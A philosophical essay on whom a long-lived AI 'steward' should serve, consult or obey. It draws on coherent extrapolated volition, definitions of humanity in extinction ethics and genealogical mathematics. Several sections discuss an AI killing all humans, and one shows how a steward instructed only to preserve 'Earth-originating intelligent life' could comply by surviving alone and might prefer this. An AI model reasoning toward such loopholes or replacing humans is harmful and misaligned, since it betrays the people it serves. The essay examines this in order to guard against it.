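# Who Counts as Humanity's Descendant Once Minds Are Uploaded, Modified or Created by People

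## What an AI steward has to decide, and why the question arises

An AI steward is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that people have made responsible for humanity's interests, possibly for thousands or millions of years. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. One question in the field is what goal a system far more capable than any human should have, if engineers knew how to give it one. Most answers mention humanity. They say, for example, that the system should do what humanity would want, protect human flourishing, or leave humanity in charge of its own future. These answers require a rule for who belongs to humanity, and over so long a period the steward will have to apply it to people with redesigned genomes, minds running on computers, and minds that people built from scratch.

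A steward's constituency is everyone it must serve, consult or obey. It starts with the founding population, the people alive when the steward takes up its task, and the dispute is over which later beings to include. Philosophers and forum writers have suggested counting the founders' biological descendants, counting whatever humans and their creations make, following individual minds through the changes they undergo, or counting those who care about what humans care about. Others would drop kinship and go by moral status, the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. These rules can give different answers even for a single hypothetical family.

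### Ruth's family

Ruth is thirty when the steward begins its work, so she belongs to the founding population. Fifty years later her household has four other members.

When her son Tomas was an embryo, a clinic heavily edited his genome to give him resistance to disease, slow ageing and a better memory. He has two human parents and looks much like anyone else, but he would need a laboratory's help to have children with an unedited partner.

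The second is Ruth's upload. A machine scanned her brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, and software turned the scan into a working model that now runs on a computer. The model woke with Ruth's memories and asked after her son. Because an upload copies the workings of a particular brain, its makers need only a good enough scan, a good enough account of what brain cells do and a large enough computer, not a general theory of intelligence. The scan did Ruth no harm, and she and the upload now spend breakfast together.

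Juno is a designed mind, which is an artificial mind that people or their creations make without copying anyone's brain. Ruth designed Juno and spent twenty years teaching it. Everything Juno knows came from human books and conversations with Ruth, but no part of it is modeled on the human nervous system.

Kito is a chimpanzee. Gene therapy and implants have raised his intelligence to about the human level, which makes him an uplifted animal. He reads, holds a job and has opinions about the steward.

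The household could also produce another kind of being, a merged mind, if the upload and Juno joined their memories and went on as one mind making one set of decisions. Two humans, two designed minds or a whole village could also merge.

Only Ruth and Tomas have undisputed counterparts today, and Tomas's are a few children with edited genomes, whose changes are far smaller than his. Whether present AI systems are minds at all remains an open question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the character it wants them to have in *Claude's Constitution*. There it says it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status, or might have it later.

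### Why no rule has had to choose until now

A census can count people without defining humanity because human ancestry, a human body, a human kind of mind and a share in human culture nearly always occur together. Counting by any one of these traits gives almost the same total. The exceptions are mild: a newborn has no culture yet, and a person with advanced dementia has lost much of what we call a human mind, but both have human parents and human bodies, and censuses count them. In Ruth's household, however, the four traits do not reliably occur together.

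| | Human ancestry | Human body | Human kind of mind | Shared human culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tomas | yes | mostly | mostly | yes |
| Ruth's upload | only through the brain it copies | no | yes | yes |
| Juno | no | no | unclear | yes |
| Kito | no | no | in part | yes |

A steward that used ancestry as its test would certainly look after two of the five and would have to think hard about the upload, while one that used culture would look after all five.

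*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that biological minds fill a small corner of the space of possible minds, and that many human moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that digital minds need not meet. One person, one vote, for example, presupposes that nobody can make a thousand copies of himself before polling day. Even researchers who only want forecasts have to decide which minds to include. The survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) told its experts to consider only digital minds that our Earth-originating civilisation creates, and only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The first condition concerns origin and the second moral weight, and both were set so that all the experts had the same class of beings in mind. A survey can simply stipulate such conditions, but a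 steward that does so is deciding who receives its care.

Courts and parliaments could settle such cases one at a time and reverse themselves later. Whether anyone can reverse a steward's mistake depends on who has standing to ask for a reversal, which the membership rule also decides.

### Three ways of belonging

Kito could belong to the constituency in three ways. The steward might owe him concern, so that it avoids hurting him and tries to make his life go well. It might also work out what he wants and let his wishes influence its plans. Or he might have authority over it, by giving it instructions or voting. Each of these can occur without the others.

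Before the uplift, Kito could suffer and so had a claim to concern, but he had no view on how a steward should govern and could not have voted on it. If Ruth fell into a coma, she could no longer instruct the steward, but it could still work out from her letters and habits what she would want. On most views, her dead mother can no longer be helped or harmed, yet a steward might reasonably take into account her wish that the family keep its orchard. Juno could turn out to feel nothing, and so have no welfare to protect, but Ruth might still appoint it to vote on her behalf.

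Anthropic published Claude's Constitution on 21 January 2026, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The document already contains a small version of the distinction. It uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, and distinguishes them from those whose interests Claude should give weight to. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Whether a party is a principal depends on its role in the conversation and not on what kind of entity it is, so an instance of Claude that directs other instances is their principal. Anthropic has thus given an AI a limited power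 to instruct while leaving open whether that AI has any welfare.

Mistakes about the three roles also have different consequences. If the steward wrongly extends concern to Juno, it wastes some resources on a machine that feels nothing. If it wrongly gives Juno a vote, the humans lose some control over their future, and if Juno can make more minds like itself, the humans may lose most of that control. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accordingly say that digital minds may have a claim to degrees of "moral and/or political status", and a mind could have more of one than the other.

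Authority is the hardest of the three roles to make work. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, and he distinguishes this from the more familiar worry that the AI might not want to comply. This difficulty is one reason for interest in schemes where the steward works out what people want instead of waiting for their orders.

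### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known scheme of this sort is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. In Yudkowsky's sense, Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

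The steward should work out what people would want if they not only knew more but also thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. His volition then does not include the murder. Yudkowsky tracks how far such reasoning has strayed from the actual person. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred, *spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* is how much his wishes contradict one another.

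The steward does this for everyone, models how people would influence each other, and acts where the results agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity may outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Stopping something takes less agreement than steering the world towards a particular outcome. Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional, because he intends CEV to start by finding out what procedure people would prefer and then be replaced by it. He also expects direct voting to gradually replace the extrapolation as people's actual decisions come to match their considered wishes. In terms of the three roles, the founders are consulted at first and gain authority over time.

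More than twenty years later, other writers cite CEV mostly as a point of comparison. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as an early case of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a method for finding the right goal instead of the goal itself, but doubts that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV yields nothing until the whole extrapolation problem is solved. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. A steward could start work under this standard before fully settling who counts as humanity's descendant, since honesty is useful whoever is included, but it would still need another way to decide whose flourishing to promote.

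### Who goes into the base

CEV needs an extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes go into the calculation. Yudkowsky chooses "humanity's billions as they exist today". The majority's extrapolated wishes would decide in a later round whether to make chimpanzees citizens. Kito would have to wait for that round. Read literally, the rule would also make Tomas wait, because he was born after the founding.

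One alternative is to extrapolate each individual separately and give all of them what they would want. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because the programmers would have to define "individual", and the rules for dealings between individuals, correctly and permanently on the first try. A collective procedure can later switch to an individualist one, but an individualist procedure can't switch to a collective one. He also argues that nothing in a six-month-old's mind wants to become a human adult; that expectation is in its genes and its parents. If the infant were extrapolated alone, it might become some strange super-infant. Other people's wishes about infants may therefore protect them better than their own extrapolated wishes would.

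Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style article that Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in August 2023, gives the fullest defence of the base. Most of the reasoning is in its discussion of animals, which gives three reasons for leaving mammals out. First, the judgement that they belong might be wrong, and building it in would make the error permanent; if people would come to favour including them after long thought, the extrapolation will show that. Second, caring about an animal's welfare is different from wanting its extrapolated wishes to help rule the Earth, and those wishes could be appalling. Third, people disagree about animals, and it is fair that those who want them protected should use some of their own share of influence to protect them.

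The article admits that the first two replies would justify too much, since the people who build the AI could use them word for word to defend extrapolating only themselves. Arbital therefore relies on the third reply, which it backs with an argument about conflict. Humans can support the project, permit it or resist it, so the natural settlement is to give each of them a vote. Other mammals can do none of these things, and neither can intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, whose wishes might also be as alien as a parasitic wasp's. The dead are a harder case, since their wishes would be familiar and some of them contributed to the field. The article leaves them out because "people who are still alive" is a simple line that everyone can find without negotiating (a Schelling point in game theory), and because the living can bring the dead in later by a supermajority.

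Young children and uncontacted tribes cannot resist anything either, and the article includes them. It gives four reasons: ignoring the powerless living seems worse than ignoring the dead, they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and the boundary stays simple. The second and third reasons apply equally to Ruth's household, since Kito will be present in the future and Ruth would certainly take offence. Juno has a stronger claim still under the argument from conflict, because it can argue, withdraw its help and hold a grudge. That argument favours existing humans only while no other kind of being can do these things. Ruth's upload also makes the boundary less simple. If she had uploaded a year before the founding, the phrase "people who are still alive" would not settle whether the base held one Ruth or two.

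Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed even the simplicity of equal weighting in a comment under the article. Some people would give equal weight to everyone alive, while others would also count every human who has ever lived, future generations, or every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate. The rich might prefer to weight people by their present influence. He thought none of these options was obvious enough to settle the argument. He added that if the aim is to prevent conflict, equal votes are an odd way to do it, because they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who are in a position to cause it.

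The article does foresee one danger to a being like Juno, which is that most people, even after ideal reflection, might accept a world in which it was legal to own artificial persons and hurt them. Arbital's remedy is to accept or reject the result as a whole according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result is rejected, the extrapolation is run again without those who would disregard everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. Even with this remedy, Juno's safety would depend entirely on what humans turned out to want.

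### Bostrom's doubtful cases

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that "everybody" doesn't settle whose wishes count. It leaves open whether to include embryos and fetuses, brain-dead people, and patients with severe dementia or in a permanent vegetative state. He also asks whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, should count separately, and whether it should count as much as a whole brain. Finally, he asks whether to include the dead, people not yet born, higher animals and other sentient creatures, digital minds and extraterrestrials.

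Bostrom considers starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else. He thinks the exact boundary might not matter much, because the doubtful cases are few compared with the adults who clearly count. That is plausible for fetuses and coma patients but much less so for digital minds, which could come to outnumber everyone else. Small groups can matter too, depending on the bargaining rule. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a rule under which each party could fall back on choosing a dictator by lottery. If 1 per cent of the people whose wishes count wanted a hell for everyone else, the others might give up nearly everything to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of it.

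Beings left out of the base may still be protected, as Bostrom also notes, because those inside may want them treated well. But if the steward acts only where there is broad agreement, a minority inside could block protection for animals or digital minds. Partly for that reason, some philosophers would include every sentient being in the base from the start. Arbital predicts the opposite result, because few people would gain much from cruelty once a superintelligence had made everyone rich, so a small group that strongly objected to it should prevail. The predictions differ because they assume different rules for handling disagreement. If inaction is the default, Kito and Juno need a broad majority of humans to want them protected, but if strong wishes can outweigh weak ones, Ruth and a few others like her might be enough.

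## How writers on human extinction define "humanity"

Philosophers who write about human extinction need some idea of what humanity is, since otherwise they cannot say when it has ended. Many address this only in a sentence or a footnote. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns collects several of these remarks, shows how much they differ, and defends her own definition.

### Four published definitions

On the simplest definition, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when the last member dies. A steward that adopted this definition could leave most questions about who belongs to humanity to biologists.

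Nick Bostrom prefers the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life". In a 2013 paper he argues that the biological concept of a species need not match what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, he thinks this would not have to be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. The phrase is also used to define existential risk, which is a wider notion than human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, counts a threat as existential if it could end Earth-originating intelligent life too early, or could ruin most of what that life might have become and leave no way to recover. Bostrom's definition requires intelligence and an origin on Earth but no connection with humans, so chimpanzees that evolved high intelligence ten million years after the last human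 died would count as humanity.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), ties "humanity" more closely to us. He writes about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. But if we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word to include them. A moral agent is a being that can weigh right and wrong and act on the result. This ability is different from the ability to suffer. Juno, the mind that Ruth designed, could qualify under Ord's definition while feeling nothing, but a designed mind that suffered terribly and could not grasp right and wrong would not qualify.

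*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover *Homo sapiens* and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", including other species and non-biological beings. Beings other than *Homo sapiens* must therefore both descend from us and have sufficient moral status. A being that felt nothing would probably fail the second condition, although some philosophers think that having aims is enough for moral status. The footnote does not explain what makes a non-biological being a descendant. The paper later argues that conscious AI could plausibly have a moral status comparable to ours and counts it on that basis, with no separate argument about descent.

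| Definition | What a being needs | Who qualifies in Ruth's household |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* only | membership of the species | Ruth, and probably Tomas |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | origin on Earth, intelligence | all five |
| Humans and new moral agents we give rise to | to be human, or to come from us and be able to act on moral reasons | Ruth, Tomas, the upload if it keeps her moral capacities, Juno and Kito if they have such capacities |
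| Humans and descendants of comparable moral status | to be human, or to descend from us and matter about as much | Ruth, Tomas, the upload if it is conscious; Juno only if a designed mind can be a descendant; Kito doubtful |

The doubtful entries in the last row matter a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill borrow rough estimates of how many lives the future could hold. If civilisation stays on Earth, the estimate is 10^14 lives without digital minds and 10^18 with them. If it spreads across the Milky Way, the estimate is 10^36 without digital minds and 10^45 with them, a billion times more. These numbers illustrate possible scenarios and are not forecasts. In any such scenario, almost the entire constituency would be digital, and whether its members counted as "humans" would depend on how the steward read the word "descendants".

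These writers defined humanity to explain what would be lost if it ended, or to decide whose lives to count when estimating the value of the future. Their definitions therefore bear more directly on whom a steward should care about than on who should instruct it. Bostrom's phrase would be an especially risky rule for deciding who should instruct it, because any sufficiently intelligent machine built on Earth would qualify.

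### Cases where the species survives

Finneron-Burns tests the species definition with cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives but humanity seems to be over. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. She doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would find this reassuring. In The Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. People still have human bodies but no complex language, art or science. In Hell on Earth, everybody's life is wretched, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government.

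She also takes an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines successive generations that each start from scratch because they don't know earlier ones existed. Frick says the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not.

Finneron-Burns mostly relies on what she suspects "most of us" would say about these cases, and reactions could well vary. Last Man Standing is also harder to interpret than it looks. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a range of 150 to 40,000 people for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last. A lone couple is far below that, so a reader who feels that humanity has ended may only be noticing that it soon will.

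A person who becomes desperately unhappy has lost much of what made life worth living, but she still exists. Humanity could likewise survive in a terrible condition. Finneron-Burns raises this possibility in response to Frick's claim that we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, noting that he leaves it unclear whether misery would end humanity or only deprive it of its value. Bostrom agrees that a small population barely surviving in misery would be an existential catastrophe, but he can say that humanity still exists and has only lost its value. Such cases show that keeping the species alive is not enough. Whether they also show that humanity is something other than the species depends on whether we include what we value in the definition.

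### Replacement, and why bodies might matter

If humanity consists of abilities and achievements, it could continue with no humans in it. Finneron-Burns asks us to imagine that everyone uploads, or that conscious AIs take our place. The new beings make discoveries, enjoy culture and have emotions, and they may live longer than we do and suffer no physical pain. If only these things matter, it is hard to explain what has gone wrong. The philosopher Derek Shiller even argues that we should engineer our own replacement by AIs with better lives.

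Finneron-Burns resists this, but she accepts that anyone who thinks human bodies matter has to say why. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she answers that it may matter to us that our own kind does these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. She concludes that humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends in all four of her cases: the tiny population, the virus, the universal misery and the replacement. In her view, a world of thriving machines with no humans is no better than one in which we have died out.

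Requiring a human body excludes both Ruth's upload and Juno from humanity. The reason for excluding them is the kinship we feel with our own kind. But Ruth has spent twenty years teaching Juno and has breakfast with her upload. If she comes to feel that they are her kind, kinship becomes a reason to include them, and the requirement of a human body needs another justification.

### Applying the definition to individuals

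A definition of humanity that mentions reason and flourishing looks dangerous for a steward to use. If the steward checked people one at a time, it would exclude people whose profound intellectual disability leaves them little ability to reason, people whose severe and lasting depression keeps them from flourishing, and newborn babies.

Finneron-Burns does not propose this, and she has a good way to avoid it. She treats humanity as separate from the individuals who make it up, and compares it to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die. A sick tree is still part of the forest. Similarly, reason, culture and flourishing could be features of humanity as a whole, while an individual needs only a human body to belong to it. On this view, the disabled woman and the depressed man are full members.

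This definition causes problems when humanity as a whole loses one of these features. After the virus, billions of people are alive but unable to speak or plan. Humanity has ended on this definition, so a steward whose constituency is "humanity" has nobody left to serve, just when people most need help. Hell on Earth is a worse case, because a steward that governed so badly that everyone became wretched would have abolished the group to which it was answerable. Misery can also lift. If a dreadful century gave way to a good one, humanity would have gone extinct and then come back, which is odd because extinction is usually understood as permanent.

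I think the best repair is to give the steward duties to every living human, whatever their abilities or happiness, and to have it also count it as a failure if reason, culture or flourishing disappeared from humanity as a whole. Finneron-Burns could accept this without giving up much, since she asks when humanity has ended, not whom an AI should serve. Her definition would then be a standard for judging how well the steward has done. The steward would still need a separate rule for who belongs to humanity, and the one that remains here, having a human body, brings back the hard questions about Tomas's descendants and Ruth's upload.

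Finneron-Burns also points out that if humanity is a collective, what is good for it can be bad for the people in it. Drastic cuts in consumption might lower the risk that climate change ends humanity, while making those alive much worse off. She is unsure whether any value humanity has could outweigh great suffering among actual people. A steward would need an answer, because over thousands of years it would often have to choose between extending humanity's future and improving the lives of people alive at the time.

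### Three kinds of extinction

Émile Torres, who works on the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes different senses of "extinction" as well as of "humanity". In a 2023 article for Salon, Torres says there are at least six types of extinction and defines three. *Terminal extinction* happens if our species dies out forever. *Final extinction* happens if our species dies out and leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* happens if we have successors but they lack some important attribute or capacity.

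Suppose that in a thousand years every biological human has died and Juno's designed children run the Earth. Terminal extinction has occurred, but if designed minds can be our successors, final extinction has not. Whether normative extinction has occurred depends on which attributes we think successors ought to have. If they ought to be conscious and Juno's children feel nothing, then it has. The classification makes disagreements easier to locate, but it doesn't settle what a successor is or which attributes matter.

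Torres argues in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that two people can both say we must avoid human extinction even though one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome its replacement by something supposedly better. The first person fears terminal extinction, while the second fears only final or normative extinction.

Torres classifies many transhumanists, who want to use technology to turn people into something beyond human, and many longtermists as favouring extinction. This charge needs some care, because Greaves and MacAskill use their broad definition to specify whose lives count, and someone can count digital successors without wanting them to replace us. But the worry about instructions is fair. If the steward were instructed only to prevent "human extinction" in the broad sense, the steward would have no instruction to stop a gradual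 and peaceful replacement of everyone in Ruth's town.

### An AI that kills everyone and survives

Torres examines a scenario, while remaining sceptical that it will happen, in which a superintelligent AI kills every human within a week in pursuit of some goal of its own, and then carries on. The definitions differ most sharply on whether humanity would then be extinct.

If AI replaces all humans and "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, humanity has gone extinct. The same is true on Finneron-Burns's definition, however clever or happy the AI may be, because no human bodies remain.

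On Bostrom's definition, humanity has not gone extinct. Torres combines that definition with a minimal account of extinction, on which humanity is extinct if there were instances of it at one time and none at a later time. The AI is intelligent and comes from Earth, so it counts as an instance of humanity. One machine is enough, and it does not need to be conscious. Excluding computer programs because they are not "life" would also exclude Ruth's upload, which Bostrom would not want. He could still call the event an existential catastrophe because it destroyed the prospect of a good future.

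Under Ord's definition, if an AI killed all humans, whether humanity survived would depend on whether the AI was a moral agent. The killing does not settle this, since human murderers are moral agents too. Humanity would survive as that AI if it understood the reasons against the killing and could have acted on them, but would be extinct if the AI could not respond to such reasons at all.

Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the AI counts as part of humanity if it is our descendant and matters morally at least as much as we do. If it meets both conditions, Torres says, killing all Homo sapiens is closer to genocide than to omnicide, the killing of everyone. In the other vocabulary, terminal extinction has certainly occurred, but final and normative extinction depend on whether we accept the AI as a successor and what we require of one.

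If the killer is the steward itself, and its only instruction is to prevent the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, as in Bostrom's definition, it can comply by surviving, because it counts as such life. The steward might even prefer this, since its own survival may be easier to guarantee than ours. None of these philosophers meant their definitions as instructions to a powerful machine, but a steward's designers might well use a published one.

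A separate prohibition on killing would deal with the worst of this. Torres distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process of dying out, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows, and holds that extinction is bad mainly because of the process. Billions of violent deaths are terrible whatever we call the survivors. But if the AI persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, and the last humans died of old age among contented machines, nobody would have been murdered and the prohibition would not apply. Whether the steward should have intervened would then depend heavily on the definition of humanity it was given.

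### The forum debate of 2025

In March 2025 a version of this disagreement came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. Users voted on whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to improve the futures in which we survive. The post announcing the vote defined "our" in a footnote as Earth-originating intelligent life, on the grounds that most of the expected value of the future probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish.

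A later addition to the post addressed almost exactly the case above, in which conscious AIs have killed all the humans and are living good lives. This did not count as extinction under the definition in use, and the organisers said they would treat that as "a feature not a bug". People who thought such an outcome both bad and likely might have a reason to vote for improving the future instead.

William Kiely objected, in the thread that Tremlett (2025) opened as *Discussion Thread*, that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the statement. By the footnote's definition, an AI could take over and wipe out biological humans this century, and this would not count as extinction as long as the AI kept running. He ignored the footnote and voted "fairly strongly agree". Another user, commenting under the announcement, had called the wording very anthropocentric because happy AIs might spread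 through space after humans were gone. That user was satisfied once an organiser pointed to the same footnote.

Tremlett, replying to Kiely, suggested a compromise under which worlds with morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, but a world in which an unconscious AI had replaced us would count as extinction. This moves from Bostrom's definition towards Greaves and MacAskill's, but doesn't require the minds to be descended from humans.

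Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to building judgements about moral value into the question, because people who do not believe in objective moral facts might disagree indefinitely about what counted as extinction. He also asked what would follow if the AI had a small amount of moral value in just one of its components. His own vote shows how confusing the wording was. He thought that the risk from AI deserved the most attention, yet he voted against giving priority to extinction, because he expected some Earth-originating intelligence to survive most AI catastrophes, including many that kill all humans. Kiely, who had set the footnote aside, was on the opposite side of the scale. The total could not show how much of the gap came from disagreement about the meaning of "extinction" rather than about what to do.

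Cotton-Barratt proposed using another participant's division of four goals: securing any future for intelligent life, making it more likely that humans control that future, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. He would have compared the first two goals with the last two. The list is useful for a steward because it treats human control as a goal in its own right. Someone could then tell the steward that a happy civilisation of AIs would be worth a great deal, but that the steward must not let one displace humans.

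## Biological descent: edited genomes, new species and mixed ancestry

Even with a definition of humanity as a whole, the steward must decide which individuals belong to it. Most people would first try parentage, which families, inheritance law and many countries' nationality laws already use. Under this rule, everyone in the founding population belongs, and anyone born later belongs if they have a parent who belongs. This definition is recursive because it uses the word it defines. To check a person, the steward checks their parents, then their grandparents, and so on. The search always ends because each step goes back in time and the steward never has to go back further than the founders.

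Tomas belongs because Ruth is his mother, no matter how much of his genome the clinic rewrote. Kito does not belong, although he and Ruth share ancestors who lived millions of years ago, because the steward counts descent only from the founding date. If it counted from those ancestors, every chimpanzee would be a member, and if it counted from the first living cells, every living thing would be.

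### One parent, all parents, or a fraction

The rule needs more detail once members have children with outsiders. Suppose a laboratory grows a community of people from genomes that its engineers wrote from scratch. They have human bodies but no parents. Ines, a founder, has a child with one of them, and the child and all later generations also find partners in that community. Ines is the only ancestor from the founding population of Odo, her descendant born ten generations later.

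Odo's status depends on whether one or both of his parents have to belong. A third possibility is to count by fractions, giving each founder a score of 1, each parentless outsider 0, and each child the average of its parents' scores. Ines's child then scores 1/2, her grandchild 1/4, and Odo (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024.

| Variant | What happens in Ines's line |
|---|---|
| One parent is enough | everyone belongs, including Odo |
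| All parents must belong | Ines's child is already excluded |
| A score of at least 1/2 | her child belongs, her grandchild does not |
| Partial membership | Odo has 1/1,024 of a membership |

People already describe their ancestry in fractions. *What is ancestry?* (Mathieson and Scally, 2020) gives the example of someone who is "one eighth X" because one of their eight great-grandparents belonged to group X. Some Native American nations require a minimum fraction of tribal ancestry for enrolment, and critics point out that enrolment shrinks as members have children with outsiders.

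Partial membership makes some sense for deciding how much authority someone has, since Odo could have a thousandth of a vote. It doesn't make sense for deciding how much someone's suffering matters, because a broken leg hurts Odo as much as it would hurt Ines.

### Descendants who carry none of the ancestor's DNA

A test of Odo's DNA would probably find no trace of Ines, so it would be a poor substitute for a family tree. Parents pass on DNA in large blocks, and the number of blocks grows much more slowly than the number of ancestors. The population geneticist Graham Coop calculates the number of blocks in *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013). Leaving aside the sex chromosomes, we inherit 22 chromosomes from each parent, and each generation adds about 33 breaks. The DNA from one parent is therefore divided into about 22 + 33(k − 1) blocks inherited from ancestors k generations back,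 and the DNA from both parents into twice as many.

For k = 10 this gives 638 blocks, but the family tree has 1,024 places in that generation, so at least 386 of them contribute nothing. The true number is higher, because blocks fall at random and some ancestors supply two or three. If, like Coop, we treat the number of blocks per ancestor as a Poisson variable with an average of 319/512, the chance that a given ancestor supplies none is e^(−0.623), or about 54 per cent. Roughly 550 of the 1,024 places therefore leave no DNA, and Odo has only a 46 per cent chance of carrying any of Ines's.

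Coop found that the approximation matched his simulations, which used real data on where chromosomes break. *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations* (Agranat-Tamir, Mooney and Rosenberg, 2024) uses the same formula. By its figures, the chance that a person carries any DNA from a given ancestor is 86 per cent if the ancestor lived eight generations back and under 2 per cent if the ancestor lived sixteen generations back.

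A membership rule based on inherited DNA would split families. Full siblings have the same ancestors but, as Mathieson and Scally note, inherit different segments of DNA from them, so the rule could exclude Odo and include his sister. A test of general genetic resemblance, which is what most commercial ancestry tests measure, would wrongly include some people with no human ancestors. If the laboratory's engineers had copied a typical human genome, the first members of their community would pass.

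Editing makes DNA an even worse guide to descent. If clinics replaced a random tenth of every child's genome, only about 12 per cent of the founders' DNA would remain after twenty generations, even in a family that never had children with outsiders. The steward would do better to keep good birth records and follow the family tree.

### How quickly everyone becomes related

Over a long future, the choice between one parent and all parents matters far more than it does in Ines's family. In 1999 the statistician Joseph Chang proved that in a large population whose members pair up at random, the most recent ancestor shared by everyone lived about log₂ N generations ago, where N is the population size. For a million people that is about 20 generations. The number of places in each family tree doubles with every generation back, so after 20 generations each tree has about a million places to fill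 from only a million people, and the trees almost certainly have someone in common.

People mostly have children with others who live near them and speak their language, rather than pairing up at random. Chang, Douglas Rohde and the writer Steve Olson allowed for this in a 2004 paper in *Nature*, using a mathematical model of loosely connected groups and a computer simulation of realistic populations. According to Olson, in *Research on Ancestry*, both methods put the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive probably in the first millennium BC and possibly in the first millennium AD. Only a few thousand years earlier, everyone then alive was either an ancestor of all living people or an ancestor of none. Coop (2019) puts that point at about 6,000 years ago.

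These dates come from models, and nobody knows ancient migration rates well. The anthropologist John Hawks thinks the rates in the 2004 paper were probably too low, because ancient DNA has since revealed much long-distance mixing. Higher rates would make the common ancestor more recent. In *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, Hawks also identifies Tasmania as the hardest case for the theory. Rising seas cut it off about 12,000 years ago, and there is no evidence that anyone crossed the strait again until European ships arrived.

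The same mathematics applies to future generations. Hawks calculates that if the population stays at eight billion for 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, at least one person now living will be an ancestor of everybody alive then. His formula assumes random pairing, so it would really take longer. In *On the genealogy of a population of biparental individuals*, Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette simulate a population of constant size and find that after many generations about 80 per cent of its original members are ancestors of everyone and the other 20 per cent have no descendants. If Earth's population keeps mixing, then after several thousand years a steward won't be able to favour Ruth's descendants over Ines's, because they will be the same people.

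An outsider's ancestry spreads in the same way. If one person from the laboratory's community moves to Ruth's town and has children there, that person has, in the model, about the same four-in-five chance as anyone else of becoming an ancestor of the whole population. If that happened, and membership required all parents to belong, the steward would have no members left to serve, although nobody had died early or changed noticeably.

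Something like this has already happened once, since some of our ancestors were probably Neanderthals, as Coop notes. If *Homo sapiens* had appointed a steward 100,000 years ago to serve only people whose parents all belonged to the species, the steward would now have few people to serve, and perhaps none.

A cut-off fraction is almost as unstable. When a population mixes freely, its members' ancestry fractions converge over the generations until they are nearly equal. A cut-off of one half would then include the whole population if outsiders supplied 49 per cent of the ancestry, but exclude everyone if they supplied 51 per cent.

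The one-parent variant avoids this collapse, which is a strong reason for a steward with a long task to choose it. But it absorbs any population its members have children with, so a few thousand emigrants could, over several millennia, turn a foreign population of billions into members. This is harmless and probably welcome when membership determines whose interests the steward considers, but if it also determines who has authority over the steward, the people giving instructions could be only very distantly related to the founders.

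The common-ancestor results also rule out using inherited DNA as the test of descent. *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations* (Gravel and Steel, 2014) proves that, under standard models, there are very probably people who are ancestors of everyone alive but have left no DNA in anyone, and it calls them ghosts. Ines could become a ghost, and a genetic test would then show that she had no descendants even though everyone was descended from her.

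### Why species membership gives no sharp line

A steward could try asking whether someone is still *Homo sapiens*. Under the best-known definition, a species is a group of populations whose members can have fertile children with one another in nature but not with outsiders. Tomas already fits this definition poorly, because he would need a laboratory's help to have children with an unedited partner.

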